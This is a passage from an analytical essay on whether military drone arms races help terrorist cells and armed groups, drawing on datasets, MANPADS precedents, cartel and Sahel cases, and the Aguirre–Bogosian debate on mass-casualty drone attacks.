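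The dataset in *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) covers 40 groups from 1994 to 2019. Only three, all backed by Iran, had acquired military-grade drones from a sponsor. The rest used civilian models. Chávez and Swed attribute Hezbollah's low share of drone use to cost and scarcity, since a group with a few expensive aircraft doesn't want to lose them to a much stronger enemy, while cheap quadcopters are easy to replace. ISIS had no state sponsor, but at its peak in spring 2017 it carried out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month.

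This is the best evidence against the idea that arms races help small groups by supplying them with ready-made weapons. If two decades of state supply led to fewer incidents than a few years of buying civilian drones, military production may matter much less than was assumed in the 2015 letter.

But the 3 per cent has other possible explanations. It is a share of the total, so the large number of ISIS flights lowers it. Hezbollah also had few occasions for large attacks, because it and Israel avoided full-scale war between 2006 and 2023. And Israel was good at stopping Hezbollah's drones, which would discourage any group, whatever it had paid for them.

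The Houthis, who had the same sponsor but were fighting an open war, account for 38 per cent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's count. All groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, account for 53.9 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3 per cent, because Haugstvedt counts only armed attacks and his data run four years longer. He also does not separate state-made drones from the civilian drones the same groups fly. Iranian drones could therefore account for at most about half of the attacks, and probably much less.

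By 2026, Hezbollah had turned to small first-person-view drones after the fall of the Assad government disrupted its supply line through Syria. A military expert close to the group put their cost at $300 to $400 each, according to Defense News' *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026), and they appear to be made locally from civilian electronics. *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026), however, cites an Israeli military source who says the group imports civilian drones from China or Iran and adds the explosives itself.

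Hezbollah's use of drones rose sharply. *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (Long War Journal, 2026) reports that Israeli officials counted 160 launched at their forces in the two months or so after early March. By mid-August the group had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). The two figures measure different things, since one attack can involve several drones and a group does not claim every launch. Hezbollah stopped hoarding its drones once they were cheap, which fits what Chávez and Swed proposed, although a new war had also brought Israeli soldiers within easy range.

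### Whether cheap military drones would change this

If cost and scarcity limited Hezbollah's use of drones, then cheap, expendable military drones should partly remove that limit. The Pentagon hopes to pay $2,300 per drone, and at that price a movement with a generous sponsor would have little reason to use them sparingly.

For a cell, being able to replace a weapon matters more than what an army paid for it. If five people steal twenty drones and can't replace them, each drone is as scarce to them as a costly aircraft was to Hezbollah. They might hold the drones back or use all twenty in a single attack.

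Even at $2,300, a military drone would cost about six times as much as the ones Hezbollah reportedly uses. A group would need a reason to seek one out, such as better reliability, a better warhead or software that picks targets without a pilot. Armies have so far bought few drones with such software, so the groups that took military drones in the past were not getting that capability, which is what Russell worries about most.

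### Capture in battle

Chávez and Swed list 18 military drones that ISIS seized in 2016 alone: 13 Iraqi, four American, including a large Reaper, and one Kurdish. In most cases the group only boasted about them on social media. One possible exception is an Iranian Shahed-129 that an insurgent group reportedly flew against American forces in 2017. Some sources suggest that ISIS had recovered it after a crash, but nobody has positively identified the operator.

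A drone like the Reaper is of little use without a control station, a trained crew and spare parts. A small cell could not capture an army's depots, let alone its technicians. The Houthis made better use of the weapons they captured because they took over much more than single weapons. According to ACLED's *Beyond Riyadh*, they captured state arms across northern Yemen after seizing the city of Saada in 2011, and an alliance with the former president Ali Abdullah Saleh let them take over parts of the state. By 2015 they were firing missiles into Saudi Arabia.

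Small cells sometimes obtain military equipment. In early 2016, Turkish security forces searched a cell of the Kurdistan Workers' Party in the town of Silopi and found an American RQ-20 Puma, a small surveillance drone. But the cell belonged to a large armed movement, and the Puma carries no weapon.

Autonomy could make captured weapons far more useful. *Stealing the Sword* (2007), a RAND study of how to keep advanced weapons from terrorists, lists ease of use as one of two features that make a new weapon attractive to them, because built-in electronics can replace training. A small drone that finds its own target needs no pilot and perhaps no control station. Capturing a crate of them would be more like finding a crate of rifles than like ISIS getting its Reaper. The danger may therefore be greater than past captures suggest.

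### Theft when a state collapses

The largest known losses of guided weapons happened in Libya and Syria. Zeigler and colleagues estimate that Libya had about 21,000 shoulder-fired missiles and Syria more than 17,000. When the two governments lost control of their armouries, looters took tens of thousands of missiles, some of which went abroad. In 2012 the Lebanese navy stopped a ship that had sailed from Libya with missiles and other arms, apparently bound for Syria.

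The Small Arms Survey's *Persistent Perils* finds that armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa continued to acquire and use such missiles from 2015 to 2023. Despite the looting, Zeigler and colleagues found no attempt to attack a civilian aircraft anywhere between 2007 and their 2019 study, although several groups had fired missiles at military targets.

A large war does not necessarily spread a state's weapons to small groups. In *MANPADS Mismanagement in Ukraine*, the intelligence consultancy Grey Dynamics warned that modern missiles could leak from Ukraine to other conflicts, but it knew of no confirmed case. Ukraine still has a working government and urgently needs its weapons. The risk may be greater after the fighting ends, when soldiers go home and the state no longer needs its stocks.

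Corruption and carelessness matter more as stockpiles grow. Suppose an army loses track of one drone in a thousand. It would probably lose none of 200 large drones, but about 340 of the 340,000 small ones that the Pentagon plans to buy. An army is also likely to keep a closer watch on an aircraft worth millions than on a drone worth $2,300.

### How often groups used missiles and rifles

The shoulder-fired missile is a good precedent for the small autonomous weapon. It is portable, most versions guide themselves after launch, and rival states made it in large numbers. Zeigler and colleagues estimate that as many as 20 countries have produced about a million of these missiles in total since the 1960s, and that perhaps 750,000 are still in inventories. They list 57 armed groups that have such missiles or probably do.

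Since 1975, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) have hit more than 60 civilian aircraft and killed more than 1,000 civilians. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* puts the number of fatal attacks at about thirty. Most happened in war zones, 64 per cent of them in Africa, and they peaked in the 1980s and 1990s. The toll is serious, but it averages fewer than two aircraft a year, even though dozens of groups could have used the missiles.

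Two attempts more closely resemble what a small group might do. In 1973 the Palestinian group Black September planned to shoot down the Israeli prime minister's plane in Rome, but the authorities foiled the plot in its final stages. In November 2002 attackers whom some investigators linked to al-Qaeda fired missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya. The missiles missed, probably because the plane carried countermeasures, according to RANE. Two failures are weak evidence of what a cell could do, but cells seem to have had very few chances to try, despite half a century of mass production.

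States supplied both Kalashnikovs and anti-aircraft missiles to their friends, but the Kalashnikov spread much further. Simpson's point about supply can explain how the rifle reached so many wars, but not fully why the missile remained less common. The difference is partly that factories made many more rifles, and partly that a fighter can use a rifle for almost anything, from robbery to guard duty, while an anti-aircraft missile has one kind of target. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) studied a random sample of terrorist incidents and found large differences in how versatile weapons were.

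Small drones are closer to the rifle in this respect, because a group can use them for reconnaissance as well as to attack people, vehicles and buildings. RAND observed in 2007 that most terrorists were conservative about weapons and preferred guns and bombs. It had found no evidence that they had even tried most of the advanced weapons it studied. That reluctance offers less protection against drones, which are becoming familiar now that dozens of groups fly civilian models. On this evidence, state-made drones could spread further than the missiles did if armies keep large stocks of them, though a group that can buy a civilian drone has less need of a military one.

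### What stockpile controls, buy-backs and locks achieved

An American programme has destroyed more than 40,000 surplus missiles since 2003, mostly old models in Eastern Europe. It has also paid for better storage, including upgrades to 71 facilities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Libya and Syria had nearly 40,000 missiles between them. Zeigler and colleagues note that some of the countries with the worst storage have poor relations with the United States and may refuse its help, and that even good storage cannot keep missiles secure once a state collapses.

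Buying weapons back has had mixed results. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the occupation authorities offered money for shoulder-fired missiles, and one person handed in more than 200 at about $250 each. Al-Qaeda in Iraq responded by offering twice the official price and giving insurgents the missiles it bought. Zeigler and colleagues add that higher prices can tempt officials to steal from government stocks, and that sellers may spend the money on other weapons.

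Their case for buy-backs assumes that the number of weapons in a country is fixed in the short run, so each purchase leaves fewer for everyone else. This is a fair assumption for old missiles in a failed state, but not for small drones while factories are making millions a year. A group that sold its military drones could also replace them with civilian ones.

In 2007 RAND proposed building an electronic lock into weapons so that a stolen weapon would be useless. The lock would be hard to bypass and would stop the weapon from working after a set date or outside a set area. RAND judged the idea suitable for only one of the weapons it studied, a satellite-guided mortar that was not yet in development. Designers have to include such a lock from the start, because one added later is easier to defeat. The producing countries would also have to agree to use it, since otherwise buyers could turn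 to a supplier whose weapons had no lock. James Bonomo, one of the study's authors, conceded in RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007) that terrorists might overcome such controls. But he expected this to take a lot of effort and leave them with an unreliable weapon, which he thought would deter most of them.

Locks remain largely untested on missiles. Twelve years later, Zeigler and colleagues still discussed them as something that could help, and hundreds of thousands of older missiles have none. Small drones are better candidates because manufacturers are still changing the designs and the weapons already depend on software. An expiry date might suit them better than a geographical limit, since armies want drones that keep working when an enemy blocks satellite signals. Armies may resist even an expiry date because soldiers would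 worry about the lock failing when they needed the weapon, and rivals racing to build drones have little reason to add a feature that slows production.

All of these measures work against thieves, and locks also work against people who capture a weapon. None of them stops a sponsor, who can take weapons out of storage and supply them unlocked. Sponsors have armed the heaviest users of state-made drones, so better storage and locks would have prevented few of the attacks so far. These measures might do more against small groups, which are less likely to have a sponsor.

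### Whether an army would lose such weapons

Sceptics of the 2015 argument object that no army would build drones for mass killing and then lose them to terrorists. They argue that hundreds of thousands of these drones would be a major industrial order, far too large for a non-state group to place, and that an army that owned them would guard them as it guards its other weapons of mass killing.

People who worry about proliferation reply that weapons also reach less careful armies, because makers sell to many governments, some of which are corrupt, unstable or friendly with armed groups. There is evidence for both parts of this argument. Forty countries bought armed drones from just three sellers in under six years, and Libya and Syria lost tens of thousands of guided missiles that their armies had never meant to share.

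Another weakness of the objection is that a group could do harm with an ordinary attack drone that an army bought to destroy trucks, rather than a weapon designed for massacres. Armies are buying these drones by the hundreds of thousands and will probably guard them more like ammunition than like nuclear warheads.

The objection is stronger for large attacks. To kill thousands of people, a group would need a very large number of working drones in one place and a way to move and launch them unnoticed. A looted depot could in principle supply the drones, but the fighters nearest to it would be militias in a collapsing state rather than a cell in a distant city. Both sides can agree that small or reckless states are a more likely source of attacks on that scale than terrorists.

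It is also unclear how much of the leakage a race among the major powers would cause. Iran would probably have developed its drones and given them to its allies whatever the United States and China were building. The Libyan and Syrian missiles mostly came from arms sales in earlier decades. A race today would add to the problem mainly by creating larger stocks of small drones in more countries, some of which may become unstable while the weapons still work.

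## What armies add to the skills, parts and software already on sale

A group that cannot get a military drone can still build its own from civilian goods. An arms race helps such a group only if it adds something that civilian firms and hobbyists would not have supplied anyway. Scharre argued that the technology for a crude autonomous weapon was already too widespread to stop, which would leave little for a race to add. If he is wrong, a race could add practical skill, a military example to copy, cheaper parts or better software.

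### The case that small groups need no arms race

Militants have armed themselves from civilian markets before. In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed innovation, in which a state controls who may work on a technology, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy it, modify it and share what they learn. States developed nuclear weapons in secret and have kept them from terrorists. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and companies sold it openly. It was cheap, portable and simple to use, and by the 1880s anarchists and nationalists were setting off dynamite bombs in European cities. In Cronin's account, militants seldom invent technologies but adopt them once they are cheap and familiar, and use them in ways their makers had not planned.

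Small drones fit this pattern, and a few very small groups misused them years before the full-scale war in Ukraine. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, gives two examples. In 2015 an environmental activist in Japan landed a drone carrying radioactive material on the roof of the prime minister's office. In 2018 military defectors in Venezuela used commercial drones with explosives to try to kill President Maduro. Neither plot needed an arms race, although the defectors presumably had some military training.

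Cronin's other main historical case, however, is the Kalashnikov, which spread through states. Her theory explains which technologies militants take up, but an army can make a technology cheap and familiar just as a civilian industry can. Civilian industry did this first for the basic drone, but it is less clear who will do it first for software that chooses targets.

The number of groups with drones has certainly grown. A UN human rights expert reported at least 20 in 2020, and the UN office and Conflict Armament Research cite research by Chávez and Swed that puts the figure at 65 criminal, insurgent or terrorist organisations. The 65 seems to include groups whose drones carry no weapons. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), which draws on reports of political violence worldwide, gives a figure of 469 groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years.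 The difference does not show a sevenfold increase, because ACLED counts militias and gangs as well as insurgents, and different rules about what makes a separate group could account for much of the gap.

ACLED's figures also provide weak evidence about whether armies drive adoption. Of the 469 groups, 58 first used drones in 2025. The other 411 must have started earlier, at an average of about 100 a year over the previous four years, or somewhat fewer if some started before the five-year period began. The number of new users therefore seems to have fallen in a year when armies were buying more drones than ever. That would be surprising if armies were the main cause of adoption, though it may only mean that most of the groups likely to want drones already had them.

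It is harder to establish where the drones came from. The UN office and Conflict Armament Research sent a questionnaire to every UN member state, and 21 had answered by early 2023. Fourteen reported that groups had bought commercial drones or parts, or had tried to. Eleven reported smuggling, and ten reported groups that built or modified their own. Eight reported supply by a state, five reported theft or other diversion from lawful owners, and four reported capture or loss in use. Governments could give several answers, and smugglers often carry civilian models, so these figures are not shares of the drones in circulation. Nobody checked the answers, and almost nine in ten governments gave none. The figure for state supply also seems high, since Chávez and Swed had found it in only three of 40 groups. Several governments may have meant the same sponsor, and governments have a motive to blame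 rival states. Even so, buying commercial drones or parts was the most commonly reported route, although governments tend to know more about foreign sponsors than about online purchases.

### Which groups take up drones

Chávez and Swed have also studied why some groups adopt drones and others do not. Swed (2019), in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, complained that scholars had barely addressed the question and that much of what they had written was speculation. In *Armed Forces & Society*, Chávez and Swed analysed data on 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 to find which characteristics were statistically associated with having a drone programme. Ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Groups sponsored by Iran, drug-trafficking groups and groups with more intense records of attacks were also more likely to adopt drones. Earlier writing had suggested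 a narrower set of users, little more than Iranian-sponsored jihadists with territory in the Middle East.

If groups learn mainly from one another, know-how can spread without any army's involvement. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, likewise describes groups that keep learning from each other as governments introduce new defences. But ties to another group can bring money, smuggled parts or second-hand Iranian training as well as advice, and the statistical result does not show which of these mattered. The study's data also end in 2019, before armies used small drones in very large numbers, so it covers a period when there were few alternatives to the civilian explanation.

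Myanmar, a more recent example, has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since the military coup of February 2021. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, improvised production and networks through which groups share what they know. None of these requires help from a foreign army, though some of the openly available knowledge may have come from soldiers in Ukraine.

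Armies have also taken ideas from militants. In *Emulating underdogs* (2023), Chávez and Swed argued that the states fighting in Ukraine were copying armed groups in their use of small drones. ISIS had dropped explosives from civilian quadcopters over Mosul years before Russian and Ukrainian soldiers did so on a far larger scale. This is evidence against the view that militants get new methods from armies. Militants could still have learned improved versions of the method from armies, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the years after Chávez and Swed's adoption data end.

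### What a war can teach

Kempkey and colleagues make the best case that military conflict adds to what is already on sale. Anyone can download software or buy a drone, but it takes experience to know how equipment behaves in real conditions, how to cope with an enemy who adapts, and how to fit a new tool into the way a group already fights. People gain this knowledge in war zones and take it with them when they leave.

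Kempkey and colleagues model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm from each success. They think skills from a war zone mainly raise the share that succeed, since training gives nobody a new motive. If training raised that share from 20 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, expected harm would rise by half. These percentages are illustrative, because they estimate only the direction of each effect, not its size. They think a higher success rate is likely in the near term, but that more severe attacks are unlikely until AI capabilities start to spread in the same way as human skills.

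Armies and armed movements deliberately pass on such skills. According to reports that Kempkey and colleagues cite, Ukraine sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian movement that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. This aid played only a modest role in the victory, according to the same reports, and the movement had been making its own drones since 2019. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security. Some Iranian know-how has therefore probably reached Somalia through the Houthis.

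All of these recipients are armed movements. The closest evidence on cells concerns people who fought abroad and came home. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadist foreign fighters returned to take part in a plot at home. The plots they joined were more likely to kill people than other plots. Hegghammer published this in 2013, before any group had used armed drones on a large scale, so his findings concern fighting experience in general rather than skill with drones.

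Flying many drones at once takes a lot of practice. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) studied 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. They used training data from Ukraine, adjusted for local conditions, to estimate the preparation behind the more advanced attacks. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali, used 18 pilots to launch about 25 drones at an army camp. They estimate that this took some 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours per pilot, which is about twelve weeks of full-time work. By their estimate, the movement also needed about 180 drones for practice and a wider team of around 54 people.

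These estimates depend heavily on how well Ukrainian experience applies to the Sahel. If they are roughly right, a cell could not prepare such an attack unnoticed, even with a veteran to teach it. Autonomy would remove much of the burden of preparation, which advice from Ukraine cannot do.

### Why most groups stood still until recently

Armed groups do not seem to learn quickly from wars. In March 2025, after three years of intense drone warfare in Ukraine, most groups' use of drones was still close to the level that ISIS had reached between 2015 and 2017. The main exception was the Houthis, who could fly drones much further because of Iranian support. Terrorists' use of drones has changed in bursts, with long periods of stability in between. Until about 2014 terrorists mostly experimented, with little success. ISIS then learned to arm civilian drones and use them in quantity, and groups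 elsewhere adopted its methods.

This long plateau counts against the idea that military innovation spreads by itself. Armies had greatly increased the number, speed and range of their drones, and anyone could watch the results online, yet most militants kept doing what ISIS had done. Alternatively, militants may take a few years to learn from armies. On that view, the war was always likely to set off another burst of innovation, because it had made large drone attacks seem normal and had shown what cheap equipment could do.

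Events since then give the second view some support. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that operators with only basic skills flew about 71 per cent of drone attacks in the Sahel in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. The time between one group's first use of a method and the next group's has shrunk to as little as two months. But the most active group in the region, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, has shown no new capability for over a year. It mostly drops explosives from reusable drones, much as ISIS did. So far only some groups have advanced beyond this level, and in the Sahel all of them are armed movements.

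First-person-view (FPV) drones are the best evidence that armies added something. By 2015 anybody could buy one, and hobbyists were racing them in organised leagues. Armed groups seem to have made little use of them as weapons until Russian and Ukrainian soldiers had used them on a huge scale and published the footage. From late 2024 the drones appeared in attacks in Syria, Nigeria and Mali. The civilian market alone does not explain a delay of most of a decade. Armed groups may have been following the soldiers' example. Haugstvedt concluded in 2024 that footage of drones in combat was likely to influence groups that had not yet used them.

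The delay may have another cause. Civilian drones became cheaper and easier to fly over the same years, and at some point they may have become good enough for groups with little training. That would produce similar dates without any help from armies. If the example did matter, it came from a war and not from the rivalry between the United States and China.

### What Mexico shows

Mexican cartels are a better guide to small groups than the movements in the Sahel, at least where they operate as gangs without controlling territory. They also had access to both commercial and military sources of capability. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports researchers' finding that cartels treat drones as commodities and depend on commercial markets and delivery networks. Some members may have had military training. According to KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster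 in Texas, Mexico's National Intelligence Center warned that some Mexican volunteers had joined foreign units in Ukraine specifically to learn to use FPV drones. Ukrainian counter-intelligence began an investigation, which the press reported in July 2025.

Kempkey and colleagues cite figures that put cartel drone attacks at only 5 in 2020, 107 the following year, 233 the year after that and 260 in just the first six months of 2023. They do not attribute this growth to training in Ukraine, and all of it came before the reports of that training. The timing does not rule out a link, though, because volunteers could have been learning in Ukraine for years before anyone reported it.

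Cartel attacks multiplied by about twenty from 2020 to 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, so nobody could have learned the methods behind that increase in the foreign units that Ukraine formed afterwards. If the second half of 2023 was like the first, the number of attacks roughly doubled each year after 2021, so growth was slower after the invasion than before it. Growth normally slows once the numbers are no longer tiny, but the totals show no sign that the war in Ukraine sped it up.

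The totals are unreliable, however. Haugstvedt could verify only 22 drone attacks in Mexico up to the end of 2023, compared with about 600 in the figures above. Official Mexican statements give much higher numbers, but without the details needed to check them. In *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026) used public information to count 221 incidents over five years, according to Small Wars Journal. That is fewer than the higher count has for six months of 2023. Part of the jump from 5 to 107 could reflect better record-keeping. A single episode can also distort the trend. Of the 20 incidents involving the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana in 2024, 15 fell within three days.

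Any effect of training in Ukraine is more likely to show in the cartels' methods than in the number of attacks. Most of the 221 incidents involved dropping explosives from small commercial drones, which groups were doing long before 2022. But the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has also begun using FPV drones that explode on contact, and it has experimented with other techniques that soldiers developed in Ukraine. It could have learned these from a returning recruit or from a video, but in either case wartime experience added to what was already on sale.

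The civilian explanation looks incomplete for Colombia. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Colombians could buy civilian drones as early as Mexicans could, but the attacks took off about three years later in Colombia. The war in Ukraine fits the timing in Colombia but not in Mexico. Colombian drug-trafficking groups could have learned from the Mexican cartels, which would explain the timing in both countries. That would agree with Chávez and Swed's finding about ties between groups, but nobody seems to have tested it.

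### Cheaper parts

An arms race could help small groups by lowering the price of parts, but a cell would gain very little from this. FPV drones already cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose military orders cut the price from $400 to $300. A cell that bought twenty would save $2,000, which is unlikely to decide whether it attacks, while a movement that bought 10,000 would save $1 million.

Movements might therefore benefit more. Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups in the Sahel are short of drones rather than skill. They think so partly because the groups have tried every advanced method but use none of them often. But price may not be the obstacle even there. At $400 each, the 25 drones in the Azawad Liberation Front's attack and the 180 for practice would have cost about $82,000, which many armed movements could afford. Getting a steady supply into a war zone is probably harder. Lyammouri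 and Milnes think large stocks would require an industry or a state sponsor, which cheaper parts would not provide.

Armies could also make parts scarcer for a time, because they buy from some of the same factories as everyone else. The shortages that delayed American orders came largely from the rule against Chinese parts, so they are not good evidence of this. Military manufacturers also use civilian parts, as the cartels do. When investigators took apart four Iranian-made drones found in Ukraine in 2022, they discovered that companies in Asia, Europe and the United States had made nearly all of the parts, many of which were ordinary commercial products.

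### Software written for war

An arms race could add most in software. Ukrainian developers have written programs that let a drone complete an attack after it loses contact with its pilot, and others that let one person direct several drones. Few civilian customers would pay for either in this form. Unlike a stolen crate of weapons, a single leaked copy of the software could in principle supply every group that had suitable drones.

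No one has reported this happening yet. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not AI capability, has moved from war zones to other groups so far. They infer, with moderate confidence, that the same routes could carry AI later. One reason for the delay may be that few groups had a use for such programs. In Haugstvedt's data, 79 per cent of attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023 involved a single drone. He assumed one drone unless a report mentioned more, so the true share is probably lower, but most attackers still likely had nothing to coordinate.

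Military software may also be less useful to a small group than it sounds. Armies collect battlefield images to train programs that recognise tanks, artillery and other equipment. A cell that wanted to attack a crowd would gain little from such programs, and Russell pointed out that ordinary civilian drones can already follow a person. The military advantage would lie more in reliability, because soldiers have tested their software against an enemy who tries to defeat it, but this matters less against an undefended crowd than against an army.

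Civilian and military developers also build on each other's work. One Ukrainian company had planned to sell a small AI drone for commercial use. After the 2022 invasion, it turned the drone into a weapon that can attack by itself, with the war providing the motive, money and testing. This example supports Scharre's view that the basic technology was already widely available, and Russell's view that the last steps in making a weapon matter, since the drone was harmless until someone had a reason to pay for those steps.

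General-purpose AI could make small groups less dependent on armies for knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a manual cannot answer questions, while a human mentor can but may be an informer. An AI system can answer questions without bringing another person into the plot. They report several attacks and plots in 2025 in which people used AI for planning, though there was little evidence that it improved the results. They expect more capable AI agents to raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. If they are right, some of the skill that veterans now bring home would become available to people with no experience of war. This would happen even without an arms race, so it would raise the total risk but reduce how much racing adds to it.

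### Data that would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that more groups will use drones, so researchers can't tell which is right from a rising total. Dates would be more useful. For each new method, researchers could record when the necessary products went on open sale, when an army first used the method widely and when each armed group first used it. If groups usually adopt a method soon after the products go on sale, whatever armies are doing, military competition adds little. If they ignore a product for years and then adopt it soon after an army does, as seems to have happened with FPV drones, armies have at least provided an example. Researchers would also need yearly prices and some measure of how easy the drones were to fly, to check whether groups adopted them because they had become cheaper or easier to use.

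A comparison between groups would be stronger evidence. Swed and Chávez released a new dataset on innovation and adoption among armed groups in 2026. With an added record of which groups had members who fought or trained in Ukraine, researchers could test whether those groups took up new methods sooner than similar groups without such members. Mexican and Ukrainian investigators may have some of this information, but they have little reason to publish it. The comparison would also need care, because a cartel that sends recruits to a war to learn about drones already wants drones badly and might have improved anyway.

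Captured drones would provide the most direct evidence. Conflict Armament Research has worked in more than 25 places affected by conflict, where its investigators examine weapons and trace their supply. Examining the drones' software in the same way would show whether a group had adapted a civilian program or copied a military one. A confirmed copy of military targeting software in a cell's drone would be better evidence that armies arm small groups than many more attacks with ordinary quadcopters.

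Most of these tests would measure the effect of the war in Ukraine rather than of a race among the major powers. To measure the race, researchers would have to find methods, prices or software that came from American or Chinese competition and not from the war. The American programme has so far delivered too few drones to have much effect on anyone else. If it grows as planned, researchers could track civilian drone prices outside the United States. If those prices fell faster after the large American orders than before them, and civilian demand had not changed at the same time, that would be some evidence that the race was helping groups that build their own weapons.

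## How much damage a small group could do

A group that owns drones still has to reach people with them and cause serious harm. Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether such a group could kill dozens of people or many thousands. Anthony Aguirre, who wrote a reply to Scharre about *Slaughterbots* with three others, argued that it could kill thousands. He made the argument on an internet forum for effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good.

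Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, classed some autonomous weapons aimed at people as weapons of mass destruction. He defined these as weapons with which one person can directly kill many others "with very little additional support structure", such as an army. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them. His definition does not require physical destruction, since chemical and biological weapons leave buildings standing, or indiscriminate killing, since a germ that attacked only people with certain genes would surely still count.

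The definition leaves open how many deaths are "many". In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd, according to CNN's *Terrorist Attacks by Vehicle Fast Facts* (2026). He needed almost no support, yet people don't generally call lorries weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre later described a serious case as one with 1,000 or more casualties, which would exclude the Nice attack. Lorries also fail Russell's test of scalability, because one person can drive only one at a time.

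### The estimate of $400 per death

Aguirre estimated the cost of an attack using tiny drones like the ones in the film. He supposed that a factory could mass-produce them for $100 each, that delivery would double the cost, and that half of them would succeed. Each death would then take two drones and cost $400, so killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A nuclear strike on a large city might kill a similar number, but a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development.

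None of these inputs was measured. The $100 is a guess about near-future technology, and Aguirre gave no source for the 50 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of development, though he thought a major military could build such a weapon within a handful of years with a fairly small programme. And it assumes that the last drone is as likely to kill as the first, although people would react once an attack began. If half of the first 1,000 drones succeeded but only 5 per cent of the other 199,000 did, the attack would kill about 10,450 people instead of 100,000, at a cost of roughly $3,800 per death. That would still be one of the worst massacres in modern history, so anyone with 200,000 drones would be a serious danger even if the estimated death toll were too high by a factor of ten.

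### Bogosian's objections

Kyle Bogosian, who had already written long sceptical posts on the subject, replied to Aguirre on the forum that practical limits would keep the death toll down. The cheapest drones do not fly far, and those with more range cost several times as much, so an attacker launching from one place could reach only a small part of a city. Launching from several places would make the attack much harder to organise. Covering even a small area would take long enough for noise and phone messages to warn people. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and the drones would soon run out of power.

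He agreed with the sceptics that no non-state group could place so large an order. By late 2020, three years after *Slaughterbots*, he knew of nobody openly developing such drones, and he took this as a sign that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Aguirre replied that the risk of nuclear war was real even though no such war had happened. He pointed to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, as evidence that armies did find such weapons feasible and useful.

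Aguirre's main reply was that Bogosian assumed defenders would improve while attackers did not, and that someone would be willing and able to protect every soft target. The first objection is not quite fair, because Bogosian had written that drones would get better and that defences could improve at the same time. The second is a stronger objection to his suggestions for protecting streets and crowds, but it doesn't address his points about range, warning and walls, which don't require a defender to prepare anything.

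The participants in the exchange ended closer to agreement about small groups than they began, because Aguirre accepted that small states were a far greater risk than terrorists, at least for attacks with 1,000 or more casualties. His view implies that a terrorist cell could commit mass murder on this scale mainly by obtaining weapons that a state had made or bought.

### What has changed since 2020

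Bogosian's point about industry is now weaker when applied to states. Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year, so 200,000 is roughly a week's output, although most of those drones need a pilot. That is still far more than a cell could produce. Armies have also used drones that choose their own targets, which weakens his inference that nobody finds them useful. But no army is known to have stockpiled the weapon Aguirre priced, a palm-sized drone that hunts individual people.

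Attack drones have not become as cheap as he predicted. The cheapest in wide use cost $300 to $400, and the Pentagon was still paying about $5,000 each in 2026. If a drone cost $400 and his other assumptions held, an attack that killed 1,000 people would take 2,000 drones and cost $1.6 million, or $1,600 per death. A rich cartel could afford that, so the higher price alone does not refute his argument.

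The least supported part of his definition is that a single person is in control. The Azawad Liberation Front needed 18 pilots to launch about 25 drones in March 2026, and nobody had fielded a fully autonomous swarm by that August. Until one person can direct hundreds of drones, a group's killing power will still depend largely on how many people it can recruit and train, as it does with rifles.

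### Fishman's case for smaller, selective attacks

Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations, thinks the focus on mass killing neglects a more likely danger. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects small groups to carry out fairly simple attacks on chosen targets with increasingly autonomous weapons. He thinks the first such attack will probably come within a few years. He discloses a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers.

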